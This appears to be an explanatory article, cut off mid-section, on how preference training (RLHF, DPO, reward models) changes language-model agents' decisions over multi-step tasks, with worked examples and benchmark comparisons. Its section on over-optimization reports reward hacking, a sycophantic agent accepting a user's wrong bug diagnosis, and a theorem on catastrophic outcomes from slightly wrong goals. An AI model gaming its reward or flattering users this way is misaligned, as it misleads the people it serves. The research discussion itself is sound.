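# How preference alignment affects the decisions of language-model agents in multi-step tasks

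## What are preference alignment and a language-model agent?

Preference alignment trains a language model to produce outputs that people, or models used in their place, prefer. Developers collect two or more replies to the same request, record which one a judge picks, and adjust the model to make similar replies more likely. Most chat assistants go through this training before release, and it shapes how they answer and what they refuse.

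A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a web search or an edit to a file, receives the result, and chooses again until the task ends. Developers usually build agents from models already trained on preferences. The original method for this training used comparisons between single replies. Researchers do not yet know whether a model trained to write preferred replies also makes good decisions over dozens of steps.

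### Pretraining and imitation

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next (Ji, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*). Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters on a huge body of text so that the token that actually follows gets as much probability as possible. The result is called a base model. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions.

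Base models continue text, which is not always what a user wants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time. Asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, the model wrote three more story assignments. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, because pretraining rewards a model for capturing the statistics of language, not for meeting the user's goal.

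The first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example replies or trajectories. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the text now demonstrates the desired behavior. For the InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations by contractors. Current datasets are far larger. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the instruction-following model of Olmo 3, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about 2.2 million examples at this stage, some of them function calls.

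Imitation is limited because an example shows the model one thing to do, but not which alternatives would have been worse or by how much.

### Comparisons and the reward model

Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons by having labelers rank between four and nine replies to each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The labelers, about 40 contractors, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

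The next step turns these choices into a number that a training algorithm can push upward. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each reply has a hidden score $r(x, y)$. If two replies to the same prompt have the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the first one wins with this probability:

$$P(\text{first beats second}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

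Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply that scores one point higher than another wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher wins about 95%.

A reward model is a network that estimates this score. Developers typically take the SFT model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$.

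The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every reply to a given prompt changes no prediction, and the score has no natural zero. A high score means that labelers working under certain instructions would probably pick the reply, but it doesn't guarantee that the reply is correct. For example, Ouyang and colleagues found that their models sometimes hedged at length on simple questions. They had told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favor hedging as a result.

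### Reward minus a penalty

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, where it let them train a system without writing down a reward function. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the algorithm, with about 31,000 prompts. These prompts needed no human labels because the reward model scored the replies instead of the labelers.

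Left alone, this process would chase the reward model's errors. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The objective is expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model by averaging $\log(\pi / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the replies that the trained model writes. A larger beta penalizes this movement more. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the kinds of replies on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, whereas maximizing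 reward alone could make the model collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each reply's probability is its reference probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, divided by the normalizer $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one.

The same difference in reward can have a small or large effect depending on beta, a setting that has nothing to do with what people prefer. Suppose the reference model gives reply A a probability of 20% and reply B 80%, and the reward model scores A one point higher. With beta at 1, the optimum raises A's probability to about 40%. With beta at 0.1, it raises it to 99.98%.

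The formula also shows that ideal RLHF reweights the replies the reference model could already write. A reply to which the reference model assigns zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward, and a very rare reply needs a large reward to become common. Actual training only approximates this optimum.

### Direct preference optimization

The solution above is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. That allows about $10^{45}$ replies of ten tokens.

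Rafailov and colleagues found a way around the sum, which they named direct preference optimization (DPO). They turned the solution inside out and expressed the reward through the policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the model in training, a frozen reference copy, and the pairs:

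$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)$$

Here $h(y) = \beta\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ measures how much more likely the reply $y$ is under the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, than under the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

Training minimizes the average loss over all pairs, without needing a separate reward model or new replies from the model being trained. At the start, the trained model equals the reference, so $h$ is zero for both replies and the model in effect gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

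As in the reward model, the loss depends only on the gap between the two replies' scores, so training can lower it by making the preferred reply more likely or the rejected one less likely. The pair can also be two whole trajectories instead of two replies, which adds complications.

DPO and RLHF with PPO are designed to reach the same optimum, but in practice they use different data. With PPO, the model is trained on replies it has just written, while in standard DPO it is trained on a fixed collection of replies that may come from other models.

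### Where the signal comes from

Nothing in these formulas requires a human. They need pairs with a winner, and developers now get the winners in several ways.

One way to get preference pairs is to have another model judge the replies. For Tülu 3, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute, the developers collected replies from a pool of strong models to about 271,000 prompts, had OpenAI's GPT-4o score them, and paired the best reply with a lower-scoring one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, estimated that this scoring cost about $10,000 and then showed that it was unnecessary. They labeled every reply from a 3-billion-parameter model as preferred and every reply from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family as rejected, without evaluating either reply. DPO on those pairs brought an 8-billion-parameter model to the level of Tülu 3 on 11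 standard benchmarks.

That result sounds odd, since neither small model was better than the model being trained. A toy experiment in the same paper shows the mechanism. Geng and colleagues took a small Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Using DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model made nearly every word a heading. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers cut the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal counts left it almost unchanged. Imitation moves a model toward the example, while preference training moves it in the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one and may carry it well past both.

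Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, built this into a full training pipeline. For their reasoning model, the preferred replies came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model in the same family. Further training Olmo 3 to imitate the larger model's outputs had made it worse, but the same outputs were useful as preferred replies. Ettinger and colleagues treat this DPO stage as a way to raise capability. Any measured effect of "preference training" on Olmo 3 therefore comes largely from contrasting a strong model with a weak one, and is little evidence of how training on human preferences affects a model.

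Conversely, reinforcement learning does not have to involve preferences. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models at Nvidia using group relative policy optimization (GRPO) throughout. In GRPO, the model writes a group of replies to each prompt, and each reply gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so that replies with above-average rewards become more likely. In the first stage, the reward was the score of a reward model fitted to preference pairs. In the later mathematics stage, it came from checking the answer against the known solution. The mathematics stage is an example of task-success RL, in which the reward comes from a check of the result, such as a passed test.

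Changing the training signal affected the results even when the algorithm stayed the same. Wang and colleagues kept mathematics out of the preference stage because they trusted a reward model less than a rule-based checker for mathematics. In an early run that included mathematics prompts, the score on AIME 2025, a competition-mathematics test, fell by 2%.

Training on comparisons may also add little on some tasks. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested how well models learn to tell good outputs from bad. Training on comparisons worked clearly better than imitation when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries. They found little difference between the two methods when outputs either passed or failed, as with code that has to pass tests. Many agent tasks are pass-or-fail, at least in how benchmarks score them.

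The reweighting formula above describes DPO and RLHF with a KL penalty, but some later training stages have no such penalty, so the formula does not describe what they converge to. Wang and colleagues dropped the penalty, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3 has none.

### The agent loop

*Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agentic system as a foundation model combined with modules for planning, tool use and memory. Such a system carries out multi-step tasks and uses feedback from its environment as it works. In its basic unit of action, the model receives an input, issues a tool call and gets back a result.

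An agent usually reasons in text between receiving an input and making a tool call. *ReAct* (2022) introduced the common form of this reasoning by adding written thoughts to the actions an agent can take. A thought changes the context the model reads before its next action, without affecting the outside world.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a Friday flight to Saturday, provided the change costs no more than 50 dollars. That request is the first observation. The model reasons that it must look up the booking and outputs a tool call, which consists of a function name, such as `get_booking`, and the booking code as its argument. Software outside the model runs the function and adds the result, an economy booking for Friday at 9:10, to the context. The model then reasons that it should check the price before changing anything and calls `quote_change` for Saturday, which returns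 a price of 75 dollars.

The agent must now decide whether to change the booking anyway, search for a cheaper Saturday flight, ask the customer if 75 dollars is acceptable, or stop and report. The trajectory is the full record of reasoning, actions and observations, from the request to the last message.

The example also shows how the two kinds of signal can differ. A judge who sees only the closing message might prefer one that warmly confirms the new flight, but checking the airline's database against the customer's limit would show that the same trajectory failed.

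Reinforcement learning describes tasks like this as a Markov decision process. It consists of

- the situations that can arise, called states, and how likely each is at the start;
- the actions available to the agent;
- a rule that gives the chance of each next state after an action;
- a reward for taking an action in a state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on earlier states or actions. The aim is a policy that collects the largest total reward over the whole task. A real agent rarely sees the full state (the airline's agent knows only what its tools have returned), so it bases its decisions on the trajectory so far.

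Ordinary text generation fits the same scheme. Chaudhari and colleagues treat each token as an action, and the prompt plus everything the model has written so far as the state. Each action fully determines the next state, which is the old text plus the new token. Their account covers only a single exchange between user and model. Ouyang and colleagues trained their models in what they call a "bandit environment", in which the model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends.

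An agent's task differs from writing a single response in ways that matter for training. The environment returns text that the model did not write and cannot fully predict. An early action, such as a non-refundable purchase, can rule out later ones. The reward may arrive only after the last step, with no indication of which of, say, forty actions earned or lost it.

### Three recurring benchmarks

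SWE-bench Verified gives a model real problem reports from open-source Python projects and counts a problem as solved when the project's tests pass on the repaired code. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments, and its third version added multi-turn tasks. Tau2-bench places an agent in customer-service conversations with a simulated user, who can also use some of the tools, and checks whether the problem was solved.

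All three benchmarks score results rather than preferences, but the scores do not always come from an agent loop. Wang and colleagues ran SWE-bench Verified through a framework called Agentless, which has the model find the faulty files, write a repair and validate it in a fixed order, so the model never decides what to do next. Their figures measure skill at repairing software and are weaker evidence about an agent's choices.

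### The alignment tax

The worry that alignment reduces capability predates RLHF for chat assistants. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* page lists a 2017 essay by the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the extra development time that an aligned system would need. According to Wiktionary, the first recorded use of the term was in a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. These early discussions mostly concerned the temptation to choose an unsafe system if it is faster to build or more competent than a safe one. The term has since come to mean a loss of capability, measurable on benchmarks, caused by training for helpfulness, harmlessness or other preferred behavior.

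In December 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a loss. They used a mild intervention, a long prompt containing 14 sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, and did no preference training. The prompt made small models worse at writing Python functions and made the two largest models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, somewhat better. It made models of every size slightly worse on a word-prediction test.

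A few months later, InstructGPT applied the term "alignment tax" to the results of RLHF itself. The models were trained to produce answers that labelers preferred, and labelers chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. But after reinforcement learning, the models did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on a test of choosing plausible sentence endings (HellaSwag), and on translation from French to English. Each test requires one answer to one prompt, so the original alignment tax was not measured on agents.

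Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement-learning updates. The model then overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the other three benchmarks. They also tried raising beta to hold the model closer to where it started. This lowered reward considerably, and performance on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover.

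## Why could training on preferred replies help or harm a long task?

Standard RLHF scores one reply at a time, but an agent succeeds or fails over a whole sequence of actions. A reply that pleases a rater can still make the agent's next step harder. But preference training can also teach skills that an agent uses at every step, such as following instructions and writing tool calls in the right format.

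### One step or many

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, write out the two objectives. Preference training maximizes the expected score of a single action $a$, which is a complete reply:

$$J_{\text{preference}} = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[r(a)\big]$$

An agent has to maximize the expected sum of rewards over a trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ steps:

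$$J_{\text{agent}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $R$ gives the reward for an action in that state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Preference training is the case where $T$ equals 1.

If an airline agent asks for the price of a flight change before making it, the request helps only later, when it lets the agent avoid a change the customer can't afford. With $T$ equal to 1, the objective includes that benefit only if the rater foresees it and scores the request accordingly.

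Including earlier steps in the prompt doesn't remove the mismatch between single-turn training and multi-step tasks. If raters see the first few steps of a trajectory and compare two candidates for the next one, the training is still single-turn RLHF because it considers only the next action, as *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) points out. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) similarly note that ChatGPT holds conversations of many turns, but its training treated each turn as a separate problem, which amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero.

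Raters may not be able to foresee how a reply will affect the rest of a task. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. Asking the user for details may be better than answering directly, but a rater can't tell without seeing what the user says next and how the chatbot uses it. The paper also mentions a seller who opens with too high a price, an offer that looks bad by itself but may be part of a good strategy.

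### How small shifts add up

The KL penalty in RLHF limits how far the model moves from its reference on a single reply. To see what this means for a whole task, write the probability of a trajectory as a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses:

$$P_\pi(\tau) = p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The factors written $p$ belong to the environment. One of them might be the chance that a search returns a particular page. They are the same whether the trained model or the reference model is acting, so they cancel when one trajectory probability is divided by the other. Taking the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum, and averaging over the trained model's trajectories gives

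$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\pi \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Lang and colleagues prove in a lemma that the divergence between two agents over a task is the expected sum of their divergences at each step.

Suppose training lowers the chance of a correct action from 99% to 97% at every step. The KL divergence is only 0.013 nats (units based on natural logarithms) per step, or 0.53 nats over 40 steps, but the chance of getting all 40 steps right falls from 67% to 30%.

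The formula averages over the states that the trained model reaches. An agent that starts skipping lookups reaches states where it has less information, and a penalty computed on ordinary chat prompts does not limit how far its behavior shifts in those states.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agent can either answer now, which succeeds 40% of the time, or look something up first, which succeeds 80% of the time. Before preference training, it picks each option half the time, so it succeeds 60% of the time.

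Raters compare the two actions without seeing how either turns out, and 70% prefer the immediate answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference implies a reward gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. With beta at 0.5, the exact solution of the RLHF objective raises the odds of answering immediately from even to $\exp(0.85/0.5)$, or 5.4 to 1. The agent then answers immediately 84% of the time, and its success rate falls to $0.84 \times 0.4 + 0.16 \times 0.8 = 0.46$.

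Now suppose that raters see one finished attempt with the lookup and one with the immediate answer, and judge them by their results. The lookup succeeds and the immediate answer fails in 48% of pairs. The reverse happens in 8%, and the other 44% are ties. If raters split the ties evenly, they prefer the lookup in 70% of pairs. The reward gap is as large as before but now favors the lookup, and the success rate rises to 0.74.

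The last column of this table shows the chance of finishing a task with five such steps if the steps are independent and all must succeed.

| Training | Answers at once | Success at one step | Success at all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 70% of raters prefer the immediate answer | 84% | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| 70% of raters prefer the lookup | 16% | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The KL divergence from the starting model is 0.26 nats per step in both trained cases, so the penalty is the same for the harmful change and the helpful one. Raising beta to 1 would make both changes smaller, with single-step success rates of 0.52 in the harmful case and 0.68 in the helpful one.

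An agent is more likely to complete a task if it can recover from failures. If it can detect a failure and gets a second independent attempt at each step, the five-step figures become 0.42 without training, 0.18 with the harmful preference and 0.70 with the helpful one.

The example leaves out a complication in judging by results: the 80% success rate of a lookup depends on what the agent does with the information, which can change during training. Lang and colleagues tested a version of this in simulated lessons between a teacher model and a student model. They played out the conversation after each of two candidate replies, compared the endings, and used RLHF to train the teacher on the resulting preferences. This teacher did about as well as one trained on direct ratings of the replies, winning 48.5% of comparisons between the two. One reason they suggest is that estimates made with the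 old policy become biased once the policy changes.

### Do raters judge rewards or decisions?

The example depends on what raters consider when they compare two actions. Researchers have formalized two possibilities for comparisons between segments, or stretches of a trajectory.

The usual assumption is that people judge by partial return, the sum of the rewards collected within the segment. For segments $A$ and $B$, the probability of preferring $A$ is

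$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{A} R(s_t, a_t) - \sum_{B} R(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret instead. Regret measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best ones available:

$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_{A} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big], \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big)$$

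$V^*(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent acts optimally from then on. $Q^*(s, a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ and acts optimally afterwards. In the worked example, the lookup has a regret of zero, and answering at once has a regret of $V^*(s) - Q^*(s, a) = 0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$. A rater who judges by regret tends to favor the lookup even though it produces nothing useful by itself.

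Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car heads toward a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the scrape has reduced the return so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second. The two models also differ when luck is involved, since a winning lottery ticket has a high return although buying it was a poor decision.

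Knox and colleagues then collected preferences from online workers about routes in a simple delivery game. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than partial return did, and reward functions learned with the regret model led to better policies. The regret model relies on raters recognizing good decisions, which Knox and colleagues expect them to do less well where they lack expertise. Judging whether the twelfth command in a software repair was wise takes much more work than seeing that a delivery truck is driving away from its destination.

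When a task ends after one reply, regret and partial return predict the same choice, because the best achievable return is the same for both candidates and drops out of the comparison. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that most RLHF for language models involves such single-step decisions.

How raters judge can decide whether standard RLHF is harmful in a task with several steps. Knox and colleagues showed in 2023 that if raters judge by regret, the score learned from their choices approximates the negative of regret, not a reward. The best action in every state then scores zero and all others score below zero. An agent can't gain by accepting a lower score now for a higher one later, so picking the best-scoring action at each step is optimal for the whole task. One-step training therefore gives the agent the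 right incentives, apart from errors in the learned score.

Partial return has a further problem in tasks that can end early. In a game where the player loses one point per step until reaching a goal, adding two points to every step doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length. But the player now earns one point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues explained in 2022 that preferences of this kind can't be used to tell the two games apart. In chat, a reply ends the episode whatever its score, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point does no harm. If a developer added up the same scores over an agent's steps, the zero point could determine whether the agent finishes early or keeps going.

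Developers can also partly influence what raters judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people followed either model closely after being trained in it, or when the interface displayed the relevant quantity. Changing only the question's wording had weaker effects.

### Optimizing the reward too far

Even a reward model that captures the right goal has errors because it is estimated from limited data, and heavy optimization favors replies that it scores too highly. The score then keeps rising while real quality levels off or falls, which is called reward over-optimization.

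*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model's flaw is hard to see at first because it ranks A above B and the language model rarely writes C. In the RLHF solution for these numbers, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.86 as the penalty weakens to a beta of 0.05, mostly because A replaces B. Quality then falls to 0.55 at a beta of 0.005, as C takes over, and to 0.4 with no penalty.

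Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human labels would have been expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. This "gold" model labeled comparisons, from which they trained smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the results fit the curve

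$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the model before optimization. Alpha and beta are fitted constants, and this beta is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold scores. In their setup, adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early, and it did not give a better gold score at the same distance from the starting model.

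DPO shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model. Models with only a weak constraint on this movement often peaked after a quarter of the training data.

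Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how far a model can move from its starting point with a given amount of preference data. They derived that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Moving further than about $\log M$ risks over-optimization, so ten times as much data allows only another 2.3 nats of divergence. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fit the predicted dependence on $M$ well, though they again used a large reward model in place of people.

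This is worrying for long tasks because divergence adds up over steps, while the safe distance grows only with the logarithm of the data. At 0.26 nats per step, as in the worked example, a 40-step trajectory is 10.5 nats from the reference. Taken literally, the formula requires about 35,000 comparisons between trajectories at that length, and more than a billion at 80 steps. These figures are probably too high, because the derivation treats the quality of each possible output as independent of the others, whereas a real reward model can generalize from one trajectory to similar ones. Aouad and colleagues also tested only single replies, although they expect over-optimization to be worse in long-running agents.

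In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the extreme case of a very capable system that pursues a fixed, slightly wrong goal in a complex environment. They prove that, under certain conditions, such a system produces catastrophic outcomes, even though simple or random behavior would be safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes instead. The theorem does not establish whether present agents meet those conditions.

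Collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model slows over-optimization, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gains shrink with each round. The survey lists wordiness and sycophantic agreement among the symptoms of over-optimization. A sycophantic agent might accept a user's mistaken diagnosis of a bug and spend the next ten steps on the wrong file.

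### Reasons to expect better agents

Tool results soon take an agent into situations that no demonstration covers, and training on preferred replies could help it still do what the user asked. Chaudhari and colleagues describe SFT as copying desirable behavior without representing the goal behind it, while RLHF tries to estimate that goal and optimize for it. If the estimate is good, it also applies to requests for which nobody wrote a demonstration.

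An agent also has to format its calls correctly, because a program that expects a function name and arguments can't make sense of a badly formatted reply as a human reader can. If 95% of an agent's calls are well formed, it gets through 20 calls without a formatting error 36% of the time. At 99%, it does so 82% of the time. A modest improvement per call therefore becomes a large one over the task, just as small losses compound into large ones. Preference pairs can teach correct formatting if the rejected replies contain broken calls or ignore instructions, but not if the replies differ only in tone.

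Rambling also does more harm the longer a task runs. Everything an agent writes stays in its context and influences later steps, so removing digressions should help it keep track of the task. But preference training does not reliably make models concise. Rafailov and colleagues note that DPO tends to amplify a preference for long answers in its data, and in their experiments smaller models picked up on length more strongly than larger ones. Developers who want concise agents have to choose preference pairs that reward brevity.

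In theory, imitation alone also suits long tasks badly. A model trained on expert demonstrations sees only the states that experts reach. Once it makes a mistake, it may end up in an unfamiliar state and make more. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites the known result that this error can grow with the square of the number of steps. With a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step and no recovery, an agent spends about 7 of 40 steps off course on average. If it recovered immediately each time, the average would be 0.4 steps.

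Zeng and colleagues suggest that RLHF improves on SFT partly because the model learns from text it has written itself, including its own mistakes. Standard DPO lacks this benefit because it trains on a fixed set of replies. RLHF on single replies gives a model practice in recovering from a bad sentence, but not from a failed tool call.

The reward also has to favor actions that work. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes models that learn to find paths through a network. When only correct paths earn a reward, a basic form of reinforcement learning is equivalent to SFT on the correct paths the model discovers. It outperforms SFT on a fixed dataset because exploration keeps adding new examples. This result supports reinforcement learning that rewards task success, but it extends to preference training only as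 far as raters prefer the paths that reach the goal.

Lang and colleagues found some direct support for the optimistic view in simulated lessons. They trained a teacher model by RLHF on comparisons between single replies and compared its lessons with those of an SFT teacher. Google's Gemini Ultra, as judge, preferred the RLHF teacher's lessons 79% of the time when the teachers had 770 million parameters and 71% when they had 3 billion. Training on comparisons of whole conversations did better still. Single-turn preferences can therefore improve behavior over many turns, at least when the judge of each reply considers its effect on the conversation, as it did here. However, the final test measured only which lessons Gemini Ultra preferred, not what a student had learned.

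### What each argument predicts

These arguments lead to different expectations about where preference training should change an agent's results.

- If the one-step mismatch is the main problem, losses should appear in choices whose value only becomes clear later, such as looking something up, asking the user or checking before acting. They should shrink when raters see how the task ended.
- If raters judge by regret, even one-step training should do little damage in fields they know well. It should do more where they can't tell a good move from a bad one.
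- The effect of a given change in behavior should grow with the number of steps that must all succeed, whether the change is good or bad. Opportunities to retry should weaken it.
- Over-optimization should show up as a rise and then a fall across checkpoints from the same training run, with a later peak when there is more preference data. A single comparison before and after training could catch either side of the peak.
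- The benefits for instruction following and format should be largest in models that have had little or poor SFT. They should appear as fewer malformed calls and ignored instructions, and a model that already gets 99.9% of its calls right has almost nothing left to gain.

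## Do agents score better or worse after the preference stage?

Testing these predictions requires scores for the same model from just before and just after the preference stage. Such scores are available for three open pipelines on software or tool-use tasks. Scores rose by a few points after preference training in Nemotron-Cascade and Olmo 3, while Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, report hardly any change in a model they trained at Amazon. The only large drop was in Nemotron-Cascade's score for following literal instructions.

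### Why not compare a base model with its chat version?

Comparing a base model with its chat version on the same agent tasks would be simpler, but the gap between them would also include the effect of SFT, where most models first see tool calls. Ettinger and colleagues used 227,579 tool-use examples in the SFT of Olmo 3 Instruct and none in its DPO stage. Agent tasks made up 46% of the nine million examples in Chang and colleagues' SFT data.

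The prompt format changes too. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues added special tokens to the vocabulary to mark tool calls, and a base model was not trained on them. When they ran reinforcement learning directly on the base model, simple prompts worked far better than the usual chat templates, so they wrote a custom prompt for each domain and removed special formatting from the test questions. Using the chat format for both models puts the base model at a disadvantage, but if each model gets its own format, the comparison varies the prompt format as well as the training.

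Results also depend on the harness, the software that runs the agent loop and supplies the tools. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on a model with 120 billion parameters, gives SWE-bench scores for the same finished model in three harnesses. The model solved 60.5% of problems in OpenHands, 59.2% in OpenCode and 53.7% in Codex. On the airline tasks of Tau2-bench, Nvidia measured 56.3%. Chang and colleagues measured 86.0% with the same model weights, using their own harness and a newer model as the simulated customer.

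A base model can have several very different chat versions. GLM-4.5-Air, INTELLECT-3 and Rufus-Air all started from the same base model with 106 billion parameters. On the telecom tasks of Tau2-bench, Chang and colleagues measured scores of 32.7% for GLM-4.5-Air, 40.8% for INTELLECT-3 and 93.0% for Rufus-Air. The result of a base-versus-chat comparison could therefore vary widely depending on which chat version the researcher picked.

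### How large does a difference have to be?

Neighboring checkpoints from one pipeline avoid most of these problems, but many of the differences between them are only a few points. Suppose two checkpoints each attempt the same $n$ tasks once, and on a fraction $d$ of the tasks one succeeds where the other fails. If neither checkpoint is really better, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

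$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{d/n}$$

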